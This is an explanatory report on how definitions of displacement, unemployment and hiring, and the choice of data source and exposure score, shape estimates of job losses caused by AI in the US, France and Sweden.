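# How definitions shape the measurement of job displacement by AI

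## Ways AI can displace workers, and the statistics that might show it

Job displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when people lose work because AI does it instead. Earlier automation raised the same worry, and in 1962 the US Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act to help displaced workers. Since then, many waves of new technology have brought layoffs first and well-paid new jobs later, often for other people in other places. CRS's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), a briefing from the research service of the US Congress, describes this history and explains why generative AI, which produces text, code and images, may differ. Generative AI works from examples instead of instructions, so it can take on office tasks that earlier machines could not.

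Studies that use labour statistics disagree about whether AI is already displacing workers. Some of the disagreement is about the economy, but a good deal of it comes from differences in what people mean by displacement and in what the statistics count.

### Four events with one name

The most visible form of displacement is a layoff, in which an employer dismisses people whose work AI now does. The official US definition of a displaced worker is similar. It covers people who lost a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished their position.

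An employer can also shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone. When people resign or retire, a manager who thinks AI can cover part of the work may leave their posts empty. The person who loses out is then an applicant who never gets an offer and will probably never learn that AI was involved. Human resources executives find AI's effects more evident in this kind of avoided hiring and in the merging of roles, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

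Sometimes AI takes over a task but the job remains. Cash machines are the usual precedent. As they spread through American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, tellers moved from handing out cash to explaining financial services. CRS notes that the number of tellers rose, and fell only later, when banking went online. Something similar may be happening inside firms now. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) summarises a Census Bureau survey in which 10% of the firms using AI said it replaced tasks, while more than 95% of firms said AI had not changed their employment.

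The last event, employment growing less than it would have without AI, is the hardest to see. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate of this kind by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and its partner RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. It would have about 33.4 million if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path, so the estimate counts 1.5 million jobs, or 4.5%, as "missing". The actual fall since April 2023 is about 700,000. The 1.5 million figure depends on a trend line that stops before the pandemic, and the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap.

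These events overlap, and counting one does not reliably measure another. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market where AI competes with people for jobs. In its main run, AI costs 70% of a human wage. Firms dismiss about 22 workers, 94% of whom find work again at some point, and human employment ends 12.2 workers lower than it would without AI. If firing is so expensive that no firm does it, employment still ends 5.0 workers lower, because AI fills openings that people would have filled. A count of layoffs would therefore overstate the net loss in the first case and miss it in the second. The split between layoffs and lost openings depends on how cheap AI is, so these numbers describe the model and not any real economy. However, simple arithmetic can also produce a mismatch between layoffs and lost employment.

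### A support team of 100

In an invented example, a company with a customer support team of 100 buys an AI system that answers routine queries. Over the next year, 15 people leave, 12 of them for other jobs and 3 to retire, and the company hires 5. It lays off nobody, and the team ends the year at 90. At another company, a similar team whose work has little exposure to AI grows from 100 to 105 over the same year.

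Layoffs are 0. Headcount is down 10%. Had the first team grown like the second it would have 105 people, so it is 15 short, and 1 − 90/105 comes to about 14%. This last figure is the kept-pace shortfall: how far a group's employment lies below where it would be had it grown like a comparison group. The two groups need not start at the same size, since only their growth matters:

shortfall = 1 − (group's end ÷ group's start) ÷ (comparison's end ÷ comparison's start)

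Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives 15 percentage points, a slightly different number for the same gap.

Tasks need a separate calculation. Suppose the AI system now answers 30 of every 100 queries, a share that has no fixed relation to the 10% or the 14%. AI may have displaced less than 30% of the work, because customers may be asking more questions now that answers come at once, and staff might never have got to some of the queries. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) makes the general point that measuring displaced hours requires a counterfactual, an estimate of the work people would otherwise have done.

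### What each source counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures US employment each month with two surveys. The household survey, or Current Population Survey (CPS), goes to about 60,000 eligible households and counts employed people. The employer survey, or Current Employment Statistics (CES), goes to about 121,000 businesses and government agencies and counts jobs on payrolls. A support agent with a second payroll job in the evenings counts as one employed person in the household survey and two jobs in the employer survey. If she loses the evening job, the employer survey's count falls by one and the household survey's count stays the same. If she leaves both jobs to freelance, she drops out of the employer survey, but the household survey still counts her as employed.

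The household survey also sorts unemployed people by how they became unemployed. For May 2026, BLS's *Table A-11. Unemployed people by reason for unemployment* shows 1.9 million permanent job losers, 916,000 people who left their jobs, 2.2 million who had re-entered the labour force (everyone working or counted as unemployed) and 818,000 new entrants. Nobody from the support team is counted as a job loser, because the 12 who changed jobs are employed and the 3 who retired are outside the labour force. A graduate who would have had one of the missing jobs may be among the new entrants, if she is looking and has found nothing else. Asking her why she has no job would not help much either. Goldschlag considers surveys of workers poorly suited to questions about the reasons for layoffs and hires.

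The employer survey would count the 10 lost jobs, but by the company's industry rather than by occupation. If the company is an insurer that also hired 10 programmers that year, the losses and hires would cancel out in the total for insurance. Two other employer surveys provide some of the missing detail. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) covers hires and separations (people leaving jobs), and divides separations into quits, layoffs and discharges, and a remaining category that includes retirements. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) report jobs by occupation, but each estimate combines three years of responses, so CRS's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) treats them as a guide to change only over three-year periods.

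Administrative data are records that someone keeps for another purpose and statisticians reuse. The main American example is the wage record that employers file each quarter for unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau links these records in its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme (LEHD), which can follow a person from one employer to the next. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) puts the delay in these data at four to six months and notes that the linked data give industry but not occupation, though some states have begun to collect job titles. Claims for unemployment benefits arrive weekly, but they cover only people who file, and the 12 who went to other jobs had no reason to file. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a private payroll company,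 to follow young workers by occupation.

A job posting can advertise several vacancies or none. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18% to 22% of online listings were "ghost" jobs that the company never meant to fill. Jobs filled internally or through personal contacts may never be advertised. But postings do respond strongly to a hiring slowdown, and they can fall steeply even when the gap in employment is modest. If the comparison team also lost 15 people, it must have hired 20 to reach 105. The exposed team hired 5, which is 75% fewer, but its employment is only 14% lower.

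| Source | Unit | Age | Occupation | Reason for leaving | The support team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (CPS) | People | Yes | Yes | Only for people now unemployed | No job losers |
| Employer survey (CES) | Payroll jobs | No | No | No | 10 fewer jobs in the company's industry |
| JOLTS | Openings, hires, separations | No | No | Quit, layoff or other | 5 hires, 12 quits, 3 other, 0 layoffs |
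| OEWS | Payroll jobs | No | Yes | No | 10 fewer support jobs, blurred over three years |
| Linked wage records (LEHD) | A worker's quarterly pay from one employer | Yes | Mostly no | No | 15 people leave the payroll, 5 join |
| Job postings | Advertisements | No | Yes, from the job title | No | About 5 advertisements |

None of these rows contains the 14%, which a researcher has to calculate from two employment series after choosing which groups to compare. The second kind of displacement, the unfilled post, is almost as hard to measure. JOLTS reports quits and hires for whole industries, so the team's 12 quits are mixed in with thousands of others whose posts employers did refill. Beech concludes that no single source can identify when firms are reducing jobs through attrition. Headcount alone is not enough either. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) points out that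 separations, hours, wages and tasks may all change while headcount stays the same.

### How AI enters the data

None of the columns in the table is about AI. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use it, but Beech notes that the bureau does not link their answers to what happens to their workers. Most researchers therefore take information about AI from other sources and match it to workers by occupation.

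Researchers use three tools to study which jobs AI might affect. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the official list of occupations, and its codes let researchers match the same kind of job across sources. O*NET, a Department of Labor database, describes the tasks and skills of more than 900 occupations. An exposure score rates how far AI could do an occupation's tasks, or how far people already use AI for them. *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026) gives the example of a receptionist who greets visitors, transcribes and proofreads. Software may take over the proofreading entirely and speed up the transcription, but it doesn't greet the visitors.

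An exposure score of this kind is assigned to an occupation rather than a workplace, so two support teams with the same occupation code get the same score even if one company has automated half its queries and the other has never bought an AI product. The score also doesn't show what employers will do. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which sorts occupations into four groups from low to very high, warns that exposure "does not imply job loss".

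### A chain of definitions

A claim that AI has displaced 14% of support workers would depend on a series of choices, each of which limits the next.

The first choice is which outcome to measure. Using the household survey, SIEPR finds that unemployment among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points among the least exposed, so this measure shows no visible effect of AI. ADP payroll records, however, show employment falling among young workers in exposed occupations. Both findings can be true because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job therefore belongs to no occupation and cannot raise the unemployment rate of an exposed one.

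The occupation code also determines who is counted in the group. If the company retitles 10 of its remaining agents as account managers, and that title falls under a different code, measured employment in the support occupation falls by another 10 even though none of them has left the company.

Then the researcher decides which occupations count as exposed. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, observes in a 2026 review of the research that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do and low on what people currently use it for. Scores based on what AI could do would put those clerks in the exposed group, while scores based on current use would put them in the comparison group.

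The comparison can affect the result as much as any change within the team. With 90 people still in the first team, the shortfall would be 10% if the second team had stayed at 100 people and about 5% if it had shrunk to 95.

The last step is to decide how many of the 15 missing jobs to attribute to AI. A shortfall of 14% means only that one team fell behind another, and Brookings lists several other ways in which exposed occupations may differ from the rest, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

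## Layoffs and hires that never happen

The official US count of displaced workers comes from the Displaced Worker Supplement, a set of questions that BLS adds to its household survey every second January. BLS's *Worker Displacement* (2026), which reports the latest results, defines displaced workers as people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their position or shift was abolished. The job must have ended in the three calendar years before the survey, which for January 2026 means 2023 to 2025.

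### Whom the official count leaves out

By this definition the United States had 7.4 million displaced workers in those three years. BLS's headline figure is 3.3 million because it counts only "long-tenured" workers, who had held the lost job for at least three years. It also counts only wage and salary workers, according to BLS's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). The other 4.1 million, or 55% of the total, had held their jobs for less than three years.

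The tenure rule removes most of the youngest workers. Someone who starts a job at 22 and loses it at 24 is among the 7.4 million but not the 3.3 million. An applicant who never gets an offer is in neither figure. The supplement is also slow, so a job lost in January 2026 will first appear in the 2028 round.

None of the accepted reasons mentions technology. Abolished positions or shifts account for 44.4% of the long-tenured group. That category probably includes most people whose work AI took over, but also people whose employers merged two departments. The number of long-tenured displaced workers has risen by 746,000 since the 2021–23 round, but changes this large clearly happen without AI. BLS's *Worker Displacement* (2024) recorded a fall of 1.0 million between the 2021–23 round and the one before it, which covered the first two years of the pandemic.

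### How a team shrinks without layoffs

Employment is a stock, the number of people in work on a given date. Hires and separations are flows, the number of events over a period. One equation connects them:

employment at end = employment at start + hires − separations

Suppose that in an ordinary year 20 people left the invented support team of 100 and the company replaced them all. In the year AI arrives, 15 leave and the company hires 5. Fewer people leave because other companies are also hiring less. A year later, the company has settled on a team of 90 and again replaces everyone who leaves.

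| | Ordinary year | Year AI arrives | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at start | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Layoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separations | 20 (20%) | 15 (15%) | 18 (20%) |
| Hires | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 18 (20%) |
| Staff at end | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The number of layoffs does not change. The separation rate falls in the year the team adopts AI, which looks like better job security. The hiring rate drops sharply and then returns to 20%, but the team is still 10 people smaller and has 18 openings a year instead of 20.

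Employers can cut many jobs without layoffs by not replacing workers who quit. In December 2025, 3.2 million Americans quit their jobs, while employers laid off or discharged 1.8 million, according to BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). If employers left one in 20 of the quitters' jobs unfilled, they would eliminate about 160,000 jobs in a month.

### Layoffs that lead to benefit claims

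Unemployment insurance claims show layoffs sooner than the supplement does. Applicants in California choose their previous occupation from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims into three groups by how exposed that occupation is to AI. It covers only layoffs that lead to a claim.

The researchers find no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. The most exposed group made 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19, but they find no statistically significant increase. Claims did rise in some smaller groups. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still at about 16,000 in May 2026.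 In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from exposed occupations rose by more than half and stayed high.

AI probably does not explain most of the 2023 peak. The peak came within eight months of ChatGPT's release, while technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, and the average exposure of Bay Area claims had started to rise several months before the release. The pandemic is less able to explain why claims remain high in 2026, but Hyman and colleagues have no information on which employers adopted AI and do not attribute the increase to AI.

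The researchers also checked whether claims data would show AI layoffs. They examined claims filed around the layoff dates by staff at six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and came disproportionately from workers in exposed occupations. About 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. Claims can therefore reveal a large AI layoff, although around two in five of the people who lose their jobs may not appear in the data.

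Young workers are especially likely to be missing from the claims data, since many have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits. Hyman and colleagues find no disproportionate rise in claims from young people in exposed occupations, but because of this gap they do not treat this as evidence against studies that find falling youth employment.

### Fewer hires of young Americans

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examines hiring using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the bureau compiles from linked wage records and publishes by age, industry and state. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industry-state combinations (such as insurance in Ohio) that were most exposed, and was stable in less exposed ones. Most of the fall came from fewer hires. Hires to replace departing workers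 also dropped, which is consistent with employers leaving posts empty.

Tucker also finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. Like the support team's hiring rate, it recovered because it is divided by the number of young workers employed, which had fallen. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) repeats this comparison with slightly different rates. Relative to other industries, the number of young people hired into exposed industries fell by about 18% between 2022 and early 2025, but the number hired per young worker already employed there fell by only about 6%.

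The measured role of hiring also depends on which hires the researcher counts. Someone who starts a job in January and leaves in February adds one hire and one separation to a full count for the quarter, but a count limited to jobs that exist at the start or end of the quarter leaves out both. The change in employment is the same under either definition, but the share attributed to hiring can differ. Meng and Chen compare young workers with 35- to 44-year-olds, and exposed industries with others, and find that young workers' relative employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% by the end of 2025. They then divide this fall between hires and separations under both definitions. The figures below are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

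| Contribution to the relative change in young employment | All hires and separations | Without jobs that start and end within the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −4.6 | −14.8 |
| Separations | −19.1 | −8.9 |
| Net | −23.7 | −23.7 |

Hiring accounts for about a fifth of the net change in the first column and more than three fifths in the second. (The net change is larger than the fall in employment because people move between age bands and the employment measures differ.) Tucker uses the second definition, which is probably better for studying access to lasting jobs, although a job that exists at the end of March may still end in April. The standard error of the estimate for all hires is larger than the estimate itself, so the data do not show how much of the decline is due to hiring.

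The household survey provides separate evidence because it tracks people as they move between employment, unemployment and being outside the workforce. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a study from the Dallas Fed, finds that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is lower mainly because fewer people move straight from outside the workforce into a job. Layoffs and unemployed people's difficulty finding work matter less. This is consistent with fewer students going directly into these jobs. The researchers who used ADP payroll records also attribute the gap they found to hiring.

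### Fewer people leaving in France

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French central bank, tracks both hires and departures, using a survey of companies' AI use and administrative records of people starting and ending permanent contracts between January 2019 and March 2026. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the main result is that permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap that narrows with age.

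Departures have fallen almost as much. Among the same age group, the number of permanent contracts ending is down 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026). Suppose an occupation used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a month. After falls of 28% and 23%, it would have 72 hires and 77 departures, so it would lose 5 jobs a month, not 28. People staying in their jobs would offset 23 of the 28 missing hires, but applicants would still face 28 fewer openings.

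This helps explain how hiring can fall steeply while total employment barely changes. According to the Banque de France summary of the study, total employment at companies reporting intensive AI use does not differ significantly from employment at other companies. But that finding compares companies and covers workers of all ages, whereas the hiring figures compare occupations and cover young people. Companies that use AI heavily could have fewer of the youngest staff even if their total headcount is stable. The hiring figures also include only permanent contracts, so a young person who got a fixed-term contract instead would count as a missing hire.

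### Fewer young employees in Sweden

In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) measure a stock, the number of people employed. They use monthly records of all Swedish employees to compare exposed and less exposed occupations within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to the other occupations. Employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3%, though this may just continue an earlier trend. More employers also had no young workers in exposed occupations.

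The researchers interpret this as a change in hiring, and write in ProMarket that AI "is changing who gets hired". However, they observe the numbers of employees and job advertisements, not hires. The number of young employees would also fall if more of them quit or if employers laid them off first. The latter is plausible in Sweden, where employment protection law favours staff with longer service when companies make cuts. Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that this law could explain part of the age pattern.

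The Swedish decline began only in 2024, while Tucker finds an immediate drop in American hiring after ChatGPT's release. The measures could explain part of this difference, because a fall in hiring takes time to noticeably shrink a workforce. Something other than AI could also have started the American decline, since few companies were using AI much by early 2023.

### Whether a lost opening counts as displacement

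BLS uses the term "displaced" only for people who have lost a job. The case for this narrow use is that it identifies particular people, whose losses researchers can measure and who can be offered benefits and retraining. In January 2026, about a third of the long-tenured displaced workers were still without work. About half of those who had moved from one full-time job to another were earning less than before.

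A missing hire can't be matched to a particular person. According to Le Monde Informatique, the French study puts the shortfall in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year. This does not mean that 75,000 young people are out of work, because some will have found jobs in other occupations, and others already had a job and would have changed employers.

The case for a broader definition is that the narrow one makes measured displacement depend on how employers cut jobs. The support team's 10 lost jobs would count if the manager had dismissed people, but not if the manager waited for them to leave. Strict dismissal rules encourage companies to wait, so countries with such rules would appear to have less displacement even if AI had taken over just as much work.

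One person's layoff can also leave someone else without a job. A dismissed agent who finds a new job may take an opening that would otherwise have gone to a graduate. The layoff count then includes the agent, who is working again, but omits the graduate left without a job.

An unfilled junior post can therefore count as the same job loss as a layoff, but it affects the person differently. Meng and Chen draw on older research into companies that recruit at junior level, train people and promote from within. Leaving junior posts empty at such a company protects existing staff but shuts out outsiders. A dismissed employee loses a wage and skills that may be useful only at that company, while an outsider loses a first wage and the training and promotions that might have followed. Nobody has yet measured the outsider's loss over a whole career for people shut out by AI. Adding layoffs and lost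 openings together is reasonable for estimating how many jobs have gone, but the total is a poor measure of how much harm people have suffered, so statistics should report the two separately.

### Low hiring with or without AI

Both definitions face the objection that young people do badly whenever companies stop hiring. Most older workers already have jobs, so when employers keep their staff but recruit few new people, it hurts those trying to get hired. Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" economy.

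The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* compares this explanation with several others, including a shrinking manufacturing sector and rising demand for AI jobs. CIO Dive reports that the economists Rodgers and Kassens conclude that AI matters, but in a "narrow, early and age-specific way". They link about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. This figure is not an estimate of displacement, because employers who want AI skills may be turning away applicants who lack them and still filling the post.

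Low hiring that affected all occupations equally cannot fully explain the falls, because they were larger in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. In France, the fall was 28.3% in exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. If the 7.5% fall represents the general slowdown, 20.8 percentage points of the larger fall remain unexplained.

An economic slowdown can affect some occupations more than others. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment among young workers, though not for the rapid fall in hires. In Sweden, job advertisements for AI-exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to others after the central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The further fall after the release was about 6% and not statistically significant. Lodefalk and colleagues note that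 with a different exposure score, more of the decline comes after ChatGPT's release.

The strongest evidence against an AI explanation comes from earlier downturns. Meng and Chen apply the same industry classification to the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and to the 2008–09 recession. Young workers' relative employment in the industries now considered exposed fell by about 15% in the first period and 18% in the second, compared with about 16% recently. Generative AI did not exist in either period, so a downturn can produce a gap of this size without it.

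In both earlier recessions, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but during the recent decline their employment has held steady or risen slightly. The recent gap is also larger than almost any that Meng and Chen find outside recessions. Low hiring alone therefore does not fully explain the decline, but the comparison does not show that AI explains the rest. To show that, researchers would need to know which employers had adopted AI before they stopped replacing people who left.

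## Who counts as unemployed, employed or outside the labour force

When an employer leaves a junior post empty, the household survey still covers the graduate who would have filled it. Whether she raises the unemployment rate depends on what she did during one week of the month and in the four weeks ending with that week.

### The three tests

BLS's *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that interviewers ask a fixed series of questions about what each person aged 16 or over did in the reference week, usually the week containing the 12th of the month. They never ask whether a person is unemployed; instead, a computer uses the answers to assign each person a category.

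People are employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey's reference week, for an employer or in their own business. People temporarily away from a job, for example because of a holiday or a strike, also count, as do those who worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business. Unpaid internships do not count as employment, according to BLS's *Concepts and Definitions*.

People count as unemployed if they had no job during the survey's reference week, could have started one, and had made at least one active effort to find work in the four weeks ending that week. An active effort, such as sending an application or asking a friend for leads, is one that could produce a job offer without any further step. Reading job advertisements or taking a training course does not qualify. Only people on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them can count as unemployed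 without searching.

People who are neither employed nor unemployed are outside the labour force. Most of them are retired, studying or looking after a family, but some are trying to get into work. A dismissed support agent who spends two months on a bookkeeping course and applies for no jobs is outside the labour force. So is a student who spends April applying for jobs that start in June, because she could not start work in April.

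People who both worked and looked for work during the reference week are counted as employed. For example, someone who loses her job on the Wednesday of that week and sends out applications on the Thursday is counted as employed for that month.

Most countries follow the international standard in the International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization*. As in the United States, one hour of work is enough to count as employed, and a job search must fall within about the last four weeks. The standard also counts people as unemployed if they could start work now but have stopped looking because they have a job that begins within about three months. The United States counts them as outside the labour force unless they searched in the last four weeks, a difference that particularly affects graduates. The standard also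 lets countries extend the availability test by up to two weeks, and it has no 15-hour minimum for family workers.

### Narrower and wider rates

The official unemployment rate is one of six rates, U-1 to U-6, from the household survey. The figures below are the seasonally adjusted rates for October 2026 from BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| Rate | Whom it counts | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
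| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 1.9% |
| U-2 | Unemployed people who lost a job or finished a temporary one | 1.9% |
| U-3 | All unemployed people (the official rate) | 4.1% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers | 4.4% |
| U-5 | U-3 plus everyone marginally attached to the labour force | 5.1% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus people working part-time for economic reasons | 7.9% |

People are marginally attached if they want a job, could have started one, and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. Discouraged workers are those in this group who stopped looking because they think that there is no job for them or that they lack the experience employers want.

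The first three rates are percentages of the labour force. The wider ones add the marginally attached (or, for U-4, only the discouraged) to the denominator as well as the numerator. For U-6 in October, in millions:

(7.07 unemployed + 1.64 marginally attached + 4.84 part-time) ÷ (170.68 in the labour force + 1.64) = 7.9%

Even U-6 leaves out many people who want to work. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, but only 1.6 million were marginally attached. The other 4.4 million had not looked for work in the past year or could not have started a job, so none of the six rates includes them. A graduate who hears that nobody is hiring and never applies would be in this group.

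U-2 comes closest to the narrow meaning of displacement, since it counts people whose jobs ended. It leaves out everyone looking for a first job.

### When unemployment and employment both fall

The unemployment rate can fall while fewer people work, because people can leave the labour force. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people aged 22 to 25, the number employed falls by 30 and the number unemployed falls by 10, while the number outside the labour force rises by 40.

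| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 750 | 720 |
| Unemployed | 50 | 40 |
| Outside the labour force | 200 | 240 |
| Unemployment rate | 50 ÷ 800 = 6.3% | 40 ÷ 760 = 5.3% |
| Participation rate | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% | 760 ÷ 1,000 = 76% |
| Employment rate | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 720 ÷ 1,000 = 72% |

The participation rate is the share of the whole group that is in the labour force. It links the other two rates:

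employment rate = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

Here the drop in participation outweighs the improvement in unemployment. If the 40 extra people outside the labour force had kept applying for jobs, 80 of the 800 people in the labour force would be unemployed, and the rate would be 10% instead of 5.3%, even though the same number of people would have jobs.

U-5 would count some of the 40, depending on why they stopped looking. If all 40 still wanted work and had searched within the past year, and nobody in the group was marginally attached before, U-5 would rise from 6.3% to 10%. After a year without searching, they would drop out of U-5 too.

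The employment rate, too, has a weakness, because it treats students without jobs like anyone else without one. Suppose 150 of the 200 people outside the labour force at the start are students, and nobody who is working or looking for work is studying. If the 40 newcomers all enrolled at college, the employment rate among non-students would rise from 88.2% (750 of 850) to 88.9% (720 of 810). If none of them enrolled, it would fall to 84.7% (720 of 850). Excluding students therefore helps to distinguish a rise in enrolment from a shortage of jobs, but it also removes people who went back to college because they could not find work.

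National figures for the past year show the same pattern as the invented group. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% and the employment rate fell from 59.6% to 59.3%, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* for November 2026. The number of unemployed people fell by 913,000 and the number of employed people by 123,000, while the number outside the labour force rose by 2.2 million. These figures cover everyone aged 16 or over, including a growing number of retired people, and new population estimates each January make comparisons across the year less exact. They show that unemployment can fall by half a percentage point without more people being in work, but they are not evidence about AI.

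### Young graduates and other young people

Unemployment rates suggest that young graduates are faring worst in the current labour market. *The Bottom Rung*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, cites New York Fed figures showing that recent graduates used to be less likely to be unemployed than the average worker and are now about a third more likely. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) finds that since early 2022 the unemployment rate has jumped for the youngest holders of advanced degrees, with no comparable rise in any other age and education group.

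Those samples are small, and the Roosevelt Institute notes that the rates may reflect longer and more intense job searches. When someone outside the labour force starts applying for jobs, unemployment rises even though nobody has lost a job.

Ozimek and Goldschlag compare graduates and non-graduates aged 22 to 25 in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, and which group appears to have fared worse depends on the measure. Unemployment has risen more among graduates, which fits the idea that AI is taking over entry-level office work. But graduates' labour force participation is about where it was in mid-2023, while non-graduates have disproportionately stopped looking for work. People who stop looking are no longer counted as unemployed, so this keeps the non-graduate unemployment rate down even though they haven't found jobs.

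The employment rate, which Ozimek and Goldschlag consider the right measure for this comparison, has fallen for both groups, and slightly more for non-graduates. Excluding students barely changes the trends, because college enrolment at these ages is close to its level of three years earlier, though non-graduates do a little worse relative to graduates than when students are included. They conclude that researchers need to explain why young people in general are falling behind other workers, rather than what has happened to graduates.

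They also doubt that AI is replacing young non-graduates directly, because few young workers hold the call centre and data entry jobs that are the obvious candidates for replacement. Between 2018 and 2021, customer service representatives made up only 2.7% of employed 22- to 25-year-olds, and data entry workers 0.2%.

A reader of the article objected that a graduate who loses an office job to AI can take work that doesn't require a degree, displacing someone without one. Only the non-graduate would then be out of work. Employment rates cannot rule this out because they measure whether people work, not what jobs they do. Ozimek and Goldschlag's comparison is strong evidence that young people without degrees are struggling too, but weaker evidence that AI has little to do with it, because AI's effects on graduates may also reach non-graduates.

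### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Comparing occupations is a more direct way to look for AI's effects. The employment rate doesn't work for this, because nobody knows how many accountants, for example, are neither working nor looking for work. Researchers who use the household survey therefore tend to use unemployment instead.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag, in *AI and Jobs* (2025), rank occupations by an exposure score, divide them into five equal groups and follow the unemployment rate of each. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. If AI were displacing many exposed workers, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group. The finding mostly holds with other exposure scores, though two of the five they try show unemployment rising by 0.2 to 0.3 points more among the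 most exposed workers than among everyone else.

Exposed workers who lose their jobs might retire or change careers instead of becoming unemployed. Eckhardt and Goldschlag check for this by looking at what workers are doing a year later. The most exposed workers are the least likely to have left the labour force, and the share who leave has been roughly flat since 2022. They are also much less likely than in 2018 to have moved to a less exposed occupation.

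The gap between 0.30 and 0.94 points looks less striking relative to each group's starting unemployment rate, which is usually lower for exposed workers. If the most exposed fifth began at 2% and the least exposed at 5.5%, close to the current rates for professional and service occupations, their unemployment rates would have risen by 15% and 17% respectively. The gap may also have narrowed since. The two increases are almost equal in SIEPR's more recent figures, although the two studies may sort occupations differently. Neither comparison shows exposed workers doing clearly worse, but the evidence that they are doing better is not strong.

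### The occupation of someone without a job

Because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, BLS calculates the rate for each occupation as follows:

unemployment rate = unemployed people who last worked in it ÷ (people employed in it + unemployed people who last worked in it)

The published tables list people who have never had a job in a separate row, and this fraction excludes them from both its numerator and its denominator. In October 2026, 6.72 million people were unemployed (not seasonally adjusted), and BLS's table lists 5.94 million of them under an occupation. Nearly all of the remaining 780,000 were looking for a first job.

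Could this omission explain why Eckhardt and Goldschlag find no effect? For workers of all ages it probably could not. The number of unemployed people looking for a first job rose by 91,000 between 2023 and 2024, according to BLS's *Unemployed persons by reason for unemployment, sex, and age* (2025). A fifth of the labour force is about 34 million people. Even if all 91,000 had been trying to enter the most exposed fifth, its unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.27 points more. Added to the 0.30 points that Eckhardt and Goldschlag find, this comes to 0.57 points, still well below 0.94. (Their study covers a somewhat longer period, so this is a rough check.)

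Eckhardt and Goldschlag also compare more and less exposed workers among the young and among recent graduates, and find that unemployment rose slightly in all these groups. They acknowledge that the comparison leaves out people who have never worked, but call the number negligible, at less than 1% of workers aged 22 to 27. However, anyone in the labour force who has never had a job is unemployed by definition. If their share rose from 0.4% to 0.8%, the unemployment rate for the whole age group would rise by 0.4 points, more than the increase they report for the most exposed fifth.

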